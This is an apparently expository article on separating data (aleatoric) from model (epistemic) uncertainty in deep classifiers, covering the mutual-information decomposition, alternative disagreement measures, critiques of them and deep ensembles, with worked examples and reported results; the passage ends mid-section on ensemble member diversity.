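# Separating model uncertainty from data uncertainty in deep classifiers by measuring disagreement

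## Two reasons a classifier can be unsure

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic and output a probability for every label. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic, using examples that people have labelled. Sometimes no label comes out clearly more probable than the others, and this can happen for two reasons. The input may not contain enough information for any predictor to be sure of the label, which is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. The other possible reason, called model uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty, is that training has not settled what the right probabilities are.

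A digit classifier receives an image of a handwritten shape that half of all readers take for a 4 and half for a 9, and that writers intend as each digit equally often. It gives each digit a probability of 50%. A second classifier, which sorts cats from dogs, receives a sharp photograph of a hairless cat. No person would hesitate to call it a cat, but every cat in the training set had fur, and the classifier also gives each class 50%.

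For the digit, 50/50 is the correct answer, and more training images would not improve on it. Whoever runs the system can accept a guess that is wrong half the time, or have the system decline to answer and ask the writer. For the cat, the remedy is to collect labelled photographs of hairless cats and train again. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, concede that the distinction may be irrelevant to an agent that has to answer immediately. It starts to matter when the system can decline to answer, or when its operators can choose which examples to have labelled next (active learning).

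The even split for the cat is a simplification. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network trained on cats and dogs will very likely not return 50/50 for a picture of a bird. The bird's features may fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, so "cat" gets most of the probability. Networks therefore often give confident answers on unfamiliar inputs, and a user who checks only for even splits will miss these cases.

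### Terms and measures

The probabilities come from the softmax function, the last step in most classifiers. The network computes a score zₖ for each label k, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two labels, a difference of about 2.2 gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, whether the scores are 12.2 and 10 or −7.8 and −10. This is why the classifier can label the bird a cat with high confidence.

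Entropy, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ, measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Log loss scores a prediction against the correct label. It is −log₂ of the probability the classifier assigned to that label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.152 bits and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 3.322 bits. Training a classifier usually means adjusting its weights to lower the average log loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ), is the average extra log loss from predicting with distribution q when the labels follow distribution p. It is zero only when the two distributions match.

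A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% should be right. Researchers check calibration by sorting predictions into bins of similar probability and counting the correct ones in each bin.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, for example when the light changes or the camera blurs. Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs from outside the training distribution, such as the bird. A detection method gives every input a score, and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate out-of-distribution inputs from ordinary ones. It is the probability that a random positive case, here an out-of-distribution input, scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is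 no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

### What the log loss is made of

The two kinds of uncertainty correspond to two parts of the log loss. Let p stand for the true label probabilities of one input, meaning the frequencies with which each label would come up if the same input occurred again and again. Let q stand for the network's output. The expected log loss weights the cost of each label by how often that label occurs. Adding and subtracting Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ leaves the total unchanged and sorts it into two pieces:

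−Σₖ pₖ log₂ qₖ = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ + Σₖ pₖ log₂(pₖ/qₖ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, derive the same identity, averaged over inputs. They call the entropy of the true distribution, H(p), the irreducible loss and the KL term the reducible loss. Because H(p) does not depend on q, training can lower the loss only by shrinking the KL term.

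Suppose a shape means 4 seven times in ten and 9 three times in ten, and the network outputs 0.9 and 0.1. The expected log loss is 0.7 × 0.152 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.103 bits. The entropy of the true probabilities is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits. The remaining 0.222 bits are the KL term, the price of predicting 0.9 where 0.7 was right:

1.103 = 0.881 + 0.222

The average loss is 1 bit for each of the two opening images. For the ambiguous digit, the whole bit is entropy and the KL term is zero. For the hairless cat, the true probabilities are 1 and 0, so the entropy is zero and the whole bit is KL.

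A single softmax output is not enough to tell which of these situations holds, because the KL term depends on both p and q, and the network outputs only q. For example, an output of 0.9 and 0.1 is compatible with every row below.

| True probabilities | Expected log loss (bits) | Entropy of the true probabilities | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1.103 | 0.881 | 0.222 |
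| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.737 | 1.000 | 0.737 |

The entropy of the output is 0.469 bits in all three rows, but it equals the data uncertainty only in the top row, where the network is right. On ordinary inputs, output entropy may be a tolerable approximation of data uncertainty, since training pushes q towards p. Malinin and Gales note that for inputs unlike the training data, nothing specifies how the network should behave, so its output may have high or low entropy. In an example from Gawlikowski and colleagues, a network trained on upright handwritten digits assigns high probability to a wrong digit at some angles of rotation.

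Even a well-calibrated classifier can give the wrong probability for individual images. For example, a classifier might output 0.9 for every image in a batch when the true probability is 1.0 for half of them and 0.8 for the other half. It is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level, but its probability is wrong for every image. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar point about medicine, where a patient cares about the reliability of her own test result and little about the test's average reliability.

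They also give the example of a coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair predicts heads with probability 1/2. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and treats every possible bias as equally likely, averages over the biases and also gets 1/2. The prediction alone doesn't show that the first person's hypotheses all give 1/2 while the second person's range from 0 to 1. Methods that compare several networks try to recover this spread, and the mutual information score, the usual estimate of model uncertainty, expresses it in bits.

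### From engineering to deep learning

Machine learning took part of its vocabulary for uncertainty from engineers who calculate how likely a structure is to fail. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The same uncertainty can therefore change category when the modeller or the model changes. A coin toss is the standard example. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) explains that the outcome is epistemic for someone who imagines a physical model with all the initial conditions, although it is usually more natural to treat it as aleatory.

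Even if the category is partly a matter of choice, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give two reasons for engineers to use it. It shows which uncertainties could be reduced. The less obvious reason is that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. An engineer who has misjudged the strength of a type of steel has misjudged it for every beam made from it. Something similar should hold for classifiers. Errors on a hundred ambiguous digits will scatter, whereas a network trained only on furry cats may well get a hundred hairless ones wrong together.

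Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations that more data of the same sort would not reduce. To test this, Kendall and Gal trained networks to label each pixel of a road scene, using a quarter, half or all of the training images in the CamVid dataset. Some networks learned to predict the noise in their own class scores, which gave the aleatoric estimate. For the epistemic estimate, they ran a network repeatedly with random units switched off and measured how much the scores varied. They then tried the networks on indoor scenes from the NYUv2 dataset.

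| Training images | Test images | Aleatoric estimate (entropy) | Epistemic estimate (variance × 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

On road scenes, the epistemic estimate falls steadily as training data increase, while the aleatoric estimate shows no trend, as the definition predicts. The indoor results fit the definition less well. The epistemic estimate rises almost ninefold, as expected, and training on four times as many road scenes does not lower it, so "enough data" has to mean enough data of the right kind. But the aleatoric estimate also more than doubles. Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data. Their depth-estimation experiment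 supports this (the aleatoric estimate goes from 0.485 to 0.461), but the pixel-labelling results do not.

Rooms may be harder to label than streets, but it seems at least as likely that the aleatoric estimate picked up some model uncertainty, because a network has to learn the noise level from data. Li describes the same difficulty with wind loads on buildings in *Aleatory and ePistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from limited records, so their model of the randomness is uncertain too. The worked example above has the same problem, with an output entropy of 0.469 bits when the true figure was 0.881.

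Hüllermeier and Waegeman also define the two kinds by whether additional information can reduce them. Their example of reducible uncertainty is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but a dictionary would give the answer. They divide reducible uncertainty into two parts. Model uncertainty concerns the choice of the family of functions that a learning method searches, since even the best function in that family may differ from the truth. Approximation uncertainty arises because the function that training finds may differ from the best one in the family. Gawlikowski and colleagues, like much of the deep-learning literature, use "model uncertainty" for both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect the choice of family to matter little for neural networks because the family is so flexible. Approximation uncertainty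 remains, and it tends to be high where data are sparse.

Researchers disagree about what counts as reducible. If a straight-line model is fitted to a curved relationship, no amount of data will remove the error caused by the mismatch. A definition based on data alone would call this error aleatoric, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it epistemic because the modeller could choose a richer model family. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an ICLR blog-track article, documents both usages and treats them as directly conflicting. The split of the log loss avoids this dispute. If the output differs from the true label probabilities, the resulting extra loss is counted in the KL term, whether the cause is too little data or too simple a model.

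### When a new input changes the category

The split still depends on which inputs the classifier receives, because the "true label probabilities" are the probabilities given those inputs. For the shape that could be a 4 or a 9, the true probabilities given only the finished shape are 0.5 and 0.5, so the data uncertainty is 1 bit. If a tablet also records the pen's movement, and the order of the strokes always shows which digit the writer meant, the true probabilities given both inputs are 1 and 0, and the data uncertainty is zero. A new network that receives both inputs but has not yet learned to use the strokes will still output 50/50 and lose 1 bit on average. All of that loss is now KL, which training on recorded strokes can remove.

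Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general case with two classes that overlap on one feature but separate when a second is added. They expect extra features to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. Like Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, they conclude that the two categories are well defined only within a fixed setting. The setting is harder to fix when a system can ask questions. In the ICLR article's example, a chatbot's uncertainty about an unclear request is irreducible given the conversation so far, but reducible if the chatbot may ask the user a follow-up question. Asking the writer about the ambiguous digit works the same way, because the reply is a new input.

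## Splitting predictive entropy into a data part and a model part

Splitting the log loss into entropy and KL divergence requires the true label probabilities, which are unknown for a real photograph. A researcher can get several imperfect estimates of them by training a number of networks separately, or taking different parts of one network, and feeding the same photograph to each. The standard method treats each estimate as a candidate for the true probabilities and averages the split over all of them with equal weight.

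Let M be the number of members, pₘ(k) the probability that member m gives to label k, and p̄(k) the average of these probabilities over the members. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄(k) log₂ p̄(k)

The p̄(k) in front of the logarithm is itself an average over members, so that average can move to the front of the whole expression:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ [ −Σₖ pₘ(k) log₂ p̄(k) ]

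The expression in brackets is the expected log loss of predicting p̄ when the labels follow member m's probabilities. Any expected log loss equals the entropy of the label distribution plus a KL divergence, which gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

The members' average entropy estimates data uncertainty. Their average KL divergence from their mean prediction is the mutual information score, which people compute in practice by subtracting the average entropy from the total predictive entropy.

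Suppose someone picks a member at random, draws a label from that member's probabilities and reveals only the label. The score, which is the mutual information, is the average number of bits of information the label gives about which member it came from. If all members give the same probabilities, the label gives no information and the score is zero. The score cannot exceed either the total uncertainty or log₂ M, the number of bits needed to identify one of M equally likely members. For two members, log₂ M is 1 bit, and for five it is 2.32 bits.

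Here are three pairs of members with the same average prediction, 50/50:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total uncertainty (bits) | Average entropy (data) | Mutual information (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A user who sees only the average prediction cannot tell these pairs apart. When both members output 50/50, the whole bit of entropy is data uncertainty, which is right for the ambiguous 4 or 9. When one member gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the other gives "dog" a probability of 1, neither prediction has any entropy, so the whole bit is model uncertainty. With 0.9 and 0.1, each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits and a KL divergence of 0.531 bits from the mean.

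The method detects model uncertainty only when the members disagree. If both members return 50/50 for the hairless cat, the formula assigns the full bit of entropy to data uncertainty, although the true data uncertainty is zero.

### Choosing which examples to label

The formula became popular through active learning. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to find the input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. The direct method is to update the model on each possible label for each candidate input, and measure the entropy of the resulting distribution over parameters. Their Gaussian process classifier has infinitely many parameters, so this entropy was not well defined.

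Houlsby and colleagues got around the problem by using the symmetry of mutual information. The information that a label would give about the parameters equals the information that the parameters would give about the label, which is total uncertainty minus average entropy and can be computed from one fitted model. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it looks for inputs on which the average prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions. Andreas Kirsch's lecture notes, *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty*, trace the underlying quantity back to Lindley's 1956 work on experimental design and credit MacKay with bringing it to neural networks in 1992.

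Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with a rule that requests labels where total uncertainty is highest. One test used an artificial dataset with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between the classes. Choosing by total uncertainty did badly because such points stay uncertain however many of them are labelled. Choosing the inputs on which a committee's votes were most evenly split also did badly, because votes leave out each member's confidence. On many of the real datasets, though, total uncertainty did as well as BALD. Houlsby and colleagues take this as a sign that those datasets contain little label noise, because the two rules choose the same inputs when there is none.

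Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, applied the same subtraction to neural networks that predict numbers instead of labels. They ran 150 rounds of active learning on three toy problems and measured the log-likelihood of the test data, where higher is better. On a curve with uneven noise, choosing training points by mutual information scored −1.79, and choosing them by total uncertainty scored −1.92. On a simulated control problem, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On data that followed one of two curves at random, the scores were nearly equal (−2.04 and −2.06) because total uncertainty and model uncertainty rose in the same places.

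The control problem also shows that model uncertainty is not always highest where data are scarcest. One corner of the simulated space had the fewest observations, but the score peaked in a different corner, where the system is harder to learn because it sometimes jumps back to its starting edge.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, used mutual information to detect adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier confidently gives the wrong label. They obtained the ensemble members by switching off random units in the network. Total uncertainty raises false alarms in this task because it is also high for an unaltered image that could be a 1 or a 7, whereas mutual information should stay low for such an image. Smith and Gal also point out that an attack can force mutual information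 down by making the average prediction very confident, because mutual information can never exceed total uncertainty.

### Other ways to measure the disagreement

The mutual information score compares each member with the mean. One alternative is to compare the members with one another and average the KL divergence over all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself:

K = (1/M²) Σₘ Σₙ KL(pₘ‖pₙ)

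Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, propose K as the measure of model uncertainty and leave the data part unchanged. They credit Malinin and co-workers, who had discussed K earlier as a measure of diversity in an ensemble. It equals the mutual information plus a second term, the reverse mutual information:

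K = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄) + (1/M) Σₙ KL(p̄‖pₙ)

For the members (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), this is 0.531 + 0.737 = 1.268 bits. For (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is infinite, because each member assigns probability 0 to the class that the other assigns probability 1.

Schweighofer and colleagues argue that mutual information wrongly treats the averaged prediction as the truth, even though it may not match any member's prediction. Their objection depends on reading pₘ in KL(pₘ‖p̄) as the prediction and p̄ as a stand-in for the truth. The derivation above instead treats p̄ as the prediction and each pₘ as a possible truth, so it does not assume that the average is true.

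On that reading, both measures are meaningful. Mutual information is the expected extra loss from predicting with the average, and K is the expected extra loss from predicting with one randomly chosen member while another may be right. Averaging therefore reduces the expected loss by the difference between them, which is 0.737 bits in the example. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) makes this choice explicit. It starts from the cross-entropy between a predicting model and the true one, and the user decides which model predicts and how to approximate the truth. However, its data part is computed from the predicting model's probabilities, so it does not measure the data uncertainty in the true label probabilities.

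Schweighofer and colleagues tested both measures on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-O contains out-of-distribution images, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The table gives the AUROC for telling each set apart from ordinary ImageNet images.

| Test images | Members | Average entropy | Mutual information | Average pairwise KL |
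|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | Random units switched off | 0.629 | 0.682 | 0.720 |
| ImageNet-O | Different last layers | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.605 |
| ImageNet-O | Different networks | 0.696 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| ImageNet-A | Random units switched off | 0.794 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet-A | Different last layers | 0.818 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet-A | Different networks | 0.879 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

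Pairwise KL usually does better, but when the members are entirely different networks, its advantage is negligible on ImageNet-O and it does worse on ImageNet-A. When the members differ only in their last layer, average entropy, the supposed data part, detects unfamiliar images better than mutual information on both sets. This is hard to reconcile with labeling the two terms data and model uncertainty.

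Variance offers another split, and it works one label at a time. For label k,

p̄(k)(1 − p̄(k)) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)(1 − pₘ(k)) + (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ(k) − p̄(k))²

The left side is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p̄(k). The right side adds the members' average variance, which is the data part, to the variance of their probabilities, which is the model part. Two members that assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for cases where some mistakes have worse consequences than others, such as diseases with an expensive treatment. Separate values for each label can also show which data to collect. In a handwritten-digit example from *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the members largely agree on how probable a 4 is but not on how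 probable a 2 or a 6 is, so more images of 2s and 6s would help.

Entropy and variance both come from the same construction, which starts with a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster reports the true probabilities. Total uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that a single prediction can achieve when any member may be right. Data uncertainty is the average of the lowest expected losses achievable if we knew which member was right. Model uncertainty is total uncertainty minus data uncertainty. Log loss gives entropies, and squared error gives variances. Sale and colleagues use this construction for single labels, and Hofman and colleagues and Kotelevskii and colleagues have built families of measures from proper scoring rules.

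The loss determines which disagreements count toward the model part. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The total is 0.25, and the data part, the average of 0.1 and 0.4, is also 0.25, so the model part is zero. The members disagree about the probabilities, but knowing which is right would not change the best guess. Mutual information for the same pair is 0.091 bits.

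The measures can also rank inputs differently. Take three inputs in a two-label problem, with two members each:

| Members' probabilities for the first label | Variance | Mutual information (bits) | Average pairwise KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.0225 | 0.066 | 0.134 |
| 0.01 and 0.19 | 0.0081 | 0.078 | 0.204 |
| 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.048 | 0.168 |

The input with probabilities 0.35 and 0.65 ranks first by variance and last by pairwise KL. Variance depends only on the gap between the probabilities. The two logarithmic measures give a gap more weight when the probabilities are near zero, as when one member assigns a label a low probability and the other assigns it almost none. Pairwise KL gives such gaps the most weight. Smith and Gal showed that variance is the leading term of a series for mutual information, which explains why variance often works as a substitute.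 The two should rank inputs similarly when average predictions are similar, and differently when some labels are much rarer than others.

### Which labels the members disagree about

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, address rare labels directly. Mutual information is already a sum over labels, and the exact share of label k is the average over members of pₘ(k) log(pₘ(k)/p̄(k)). This share shrinks towards zero as the label becomes rare. Variance has the same problem, since it can never exceed p̄(k)(1 − p̄(k)). At an average probability of 0.01, even total disagreement gives a variance below 0.01. Toure and Stephens therefore approximate the entropy around the average prediction and keep the first term that reflects disagreement:

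Cₖ = (variance of the members' probabilities for label k) / (2 p̄(k))

The division by p̄(k) comes from the curvature of the entropy, which is large near zero. It raises the upper limit for a very rare label from zero to about one half. The Cₖ add up to roughly the mutual information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For the members 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits, compared with an exact score of 0.531 bits. The approximation is worst when the members' probabilities are strongly skewed, so Toure and Stephens add a skewness check to flag unreliable values.

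One test of Cₖ used 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic eye disease. The system could refer uncertain cases to a doctor, and the dangerous error was to keep a severe case and call it safe. Averaged over all possible referral rates, the rate of this error was 0.436 when the system referred patients by mutual information, 0.285 when it used the larger Cₖ of the two severe grades, and 0.650 when it used the summed variance of those grades. Variance should fail when probabilities are low, and the most severe grade had an average probability of only about 0.06. Focusing on the severe grades was not enough by itself, since a separate mutual information score for each of them gave 0.452, no better than ordinary mutual information.

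The result depends heavily on how the members are produced. Those figures are for a network that learned a distribution over its weights. When the members came from switching off random units, Cₖ lost nearly all of its advantage (0.419 against 0.425). Another of the paper's scores did best with these members, at 0.197. It rises when the members differ in how they split probability between a safe grade and a severe one.

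The sum of the Cₖ adds little to mutual information. On the retina images, the two measures gave almost identical rankings (rank correlation 0.998). For detecting out-of-distribution inputs, the sum raised the AUROC from 0.724 to 0.735 on pictures of clothing versus Japanese characters, and from 0.802 to 0.815 on records of intensive-care patients versus newborns. The second gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. The Cₖ are useful mainly because they show which labels the disagreement falls on. Two kinds of error on the most severe grade, calling the eye healthy and underestimating the disease by one step, had nearly the same mutual information (0.024 and 0.027 nats), but the disagreement fell on different labels.

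### The objections of Wimmer and colleagues

All these variants take for granted that disagreement is the right thing to measure. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question that for mutual information. They consider a distribution over possible label probabilities, of which an ensemble is a small sample, and list properties that measures of uncertainty should have:

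- No measure is ever negative.
- Model uncertainty is zero when all the weight is on one set of label probabilities.
- Model and total uncertainty are highest when every set of label probabilities is equally likely.
- Spreading the distribution out while keeping its mean fixed does not lower model or total uncertainty. In a strict version, it raises both.
- Moving the distribution closer to the even split, without changing its shape, does not lower data or total uncertainty.
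- Moving it anywhere, without changing its shape, leaves model uncertainty the same.

Mutual information lacks the third property. For the coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, total uncertainty is 1 bit, but mutual information is only 0.28 bits and average entropy is 0.72. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, mutual information is 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues find this backwards, arguing that someone who has narrowed the possibilities down to two knows more than someone who has excluded nothing. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses, not ignorance. Total uncertainty depends only on the mean bias, so it is 1 bit in both cases and lacks the strict version of the fourth property.

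The last property fails too. A bias spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 is as uncertain as one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, but their scores differ. Wimmer and colleagues report scores of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Integrating the entropy over the two ranges gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the difference is real but much smaller than they report.

They also claim that mutual information can fall when the distribution spreads out around a fixed mean. This appears to be a mistake. In their example the bias is first either 0.45 or 0.95, and then anything from 0 to 1, so the mean moves from 0.70 to 0.50, and mutual information rises from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. No example can work, because entropy is a concave function. Spreading the distribution out around the same mean lowers the average entropy and leaves the total entropy unchanged, so mutual information, which is the difference between them, has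 to grow. Toure and Stephens repeat the claim when they list the advantages of Cₖ, but Cₖ doesn't have that advantage if the claim is wrong.

A more serious objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of the data and model parts. A learner who has seen no data should have the highest possible total uncertainty and the highest possible model uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, nothing remains for the data part, even when the labels are noisy. Mutual information avoids this contradiction only because it is below its maximum before the learner sees any data. Wimmer and colleagues stress that the average entropy is an estimate made by learners who may be wrong, and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true data uncertainty.

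Their experiments support this. They trained ensembles of ten networks on increasing shares of two image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They repeated the experiment with the Laplace approximation, which draws ensemble members from a bell curve around the weights of one trained network. Adding training images does not change the true data uncertainty, but in three of the four combinations of method and image collection, the average entropy used to estimate it started high and fell, most visibly on the colour photographs. Part of that average entropy must therefore have come from a lack of training data.

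Wimmer and colleagues then lowered the resolution of the images in steps. At a tenth of the original resolution, an image has only three by three pixels. The ensembles' average entropy rose as it should, but mutual information stayed low and almost constant even as accuracy collapsed. They count this against mutual information because they expected model uncertainty to rise somewhat too. This objection seems less convincing. If the networks were trained on plenty of equally coarse images, they may have learned quite well how uncertain the class is given nine pixels, and low model uncertainty would be correct.

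To test distribution shift, they trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on shapes closer and closer to a square. The ensemble showed mainly data uncertainty, roughly as expected, but most of the increase for the Laplace members was in model uncertainty. On random polygons, which belong to neither class, uncertainty rose for both methods. The increase was almost entirely in the model part for the Laplace members and in both parts for the ensemble. The formula was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the members.

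### The case for mutual information

Kirsch's *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* contains an argument that answers part of this criticism, although the argument is not framed as a reply. Suppose one of the members is right, each with equal probability, and someone has to commit to a single prediction q. The expected extra loss, compared with knowing the right member, is

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖q) = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄) + KL(p̄‖q)

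The last term is never negative and is zero when q equals p̄. The average is therefore the best available prediction, and the mutual information is the log loss that remains because we don't know which member is right.

This explains the scores for the two coins. For the coin of unknown bias, many of the possible biases lie near one half, where predicting 50/50 adds little loss compared with knowing the bias, and the average extra loss is 0.28 bits. For the coin with two heads or two tails, predicting 50/50 adds a full bit in either case. Wimmer and colleagues are right that this score does not measure ignorance, but the loss caused by ignorance is arguably more useful for deciding whether to trust a prediction or pay for another label. Sale and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, acknowledge that the property at issue is controversial in statistics and decision theory.

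A similar reply applies to the requirement that model uncertainty should not depend on location. Toure and Stephens defend violating it because a measure that ignores location cannot correct for rare labels. Under log loss, an error of five percentage points matters little around 50% and a great deal around 5%. Someone with a different loss can use the corresponding split, and the variance split satisfies the requirement.

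The defence does not justify using average entropy to estimate data uncertainty. It also requires that the right answer be among the candidates and that their weights reflect what the training data support. Deep ensembles usually have five to ten members because each one takes a lot of compute to train, and Wimmer and colleagues warn that such a small sample will miss some of the plausible answers.

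Toure and Stephens measured how much the members matter. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random and divided the percentage change in the model estimate by the percentage change in the data estimate. With small colour photographs and networks trained from scratch to represent uncertainty in all their weights, the ratio for mutual information never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value. When they kept a pretrained network fixed and represented uncertainty only in a new final part, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83. Some increase in the model estimate is justified, because noisy labels determine the true probabilities less precisely, but that applies to both kinds of network and can hardly explain so large a gap.

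## Disagreement among separately trained networks

The simplest way to get members that differ is to train the same network several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed this as a general way to estimate uncertainty:

1. Choose one architecture and a proper scoring rule, such as log loss, to train it with.
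2. Train M copies on the full training set. Each copy starts from its own random weights and sees the examples in its own random order.
3. For a new input, run all M networks and average their probabilities with equal weight.

A set of separately trained networks used together is called a deep ensemble. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" recommends five networks and treats training on adversarial examples as optional because it helped only on some datasets. Five networks need five times the computation and memory of one, although they can train in parallel. On ImageNet, a single network mislabelled 22.2% of the test images and had a log loss of 0.959. Five networks together reached 19.1% and 0.809, and ten reached 18.7% and 0.789, so most of the benefit came from the first five.

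Older ensemble methods also varied the data by training each member on a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the training set but drawn from it at random with replacement. The chance that n draws all miss a given example is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse, and that random initial weights and a random order of training examples produced enough variety. They kept the data fixed for accuracy, but this choice also affects what disagreement among the members means.

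"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" measures disagreement by adding up the KL divergence of each network's prediction from the average prediction. This sum equals the mutual information score multiplied by the number of networks. When the networks were trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, they agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that look unlike any digit. This was an informal check on example images. The paper's main tests on unfamiliar classes used total uncertainty, so they did not show that the data and model parts of that uncertainty measure different things.

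### Why different starts give different functions

The loss of a neural network has many separate valleys. Training moves downhill in small steps, so the starting weights largely determine which valley it ends in. But different weights can give identical predictions. For example, swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the output.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared both the weights and the predictions of trained networks in *Deep Ensembles*. On CIFAR-10, the weight vectors of two separately initialized networks were almost at right angles. The networks also gave different top labels on many test images, whereas snapshots from late in a single training run largely agreed. Less accurate networks tend to disagree more because they make different mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement rate by the error rate. After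 this adjustment, separately trained networks still combined accuracy and variety better than networks made by perturbing a single trained one. The advantage was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

A network seems to settle into a valley early in training. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes an earlier finding that if a network is copied after some early point and the copies continue training with different data orders, moving in a straight line from one copy's weights to another's does not raise the loss much. Shuffling the data probably adds little variety after that point. Ensemble members that all start from the same pretrained network may therefore be less varied than members trained from scratch.

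Members should differ most where the training data do not constrain them. For example, suppose a classifier with two weights computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and gives "cat" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The feature x₂ measures bare skin and is zero in every training photograph. For an image with label y (1 for cat, 0 for dog) and predicted probability p, the slope of the log loss with respect to w₂ is proportional to (p − y)x₂. This slope is zero for every training photograph, so training never changes w₂.

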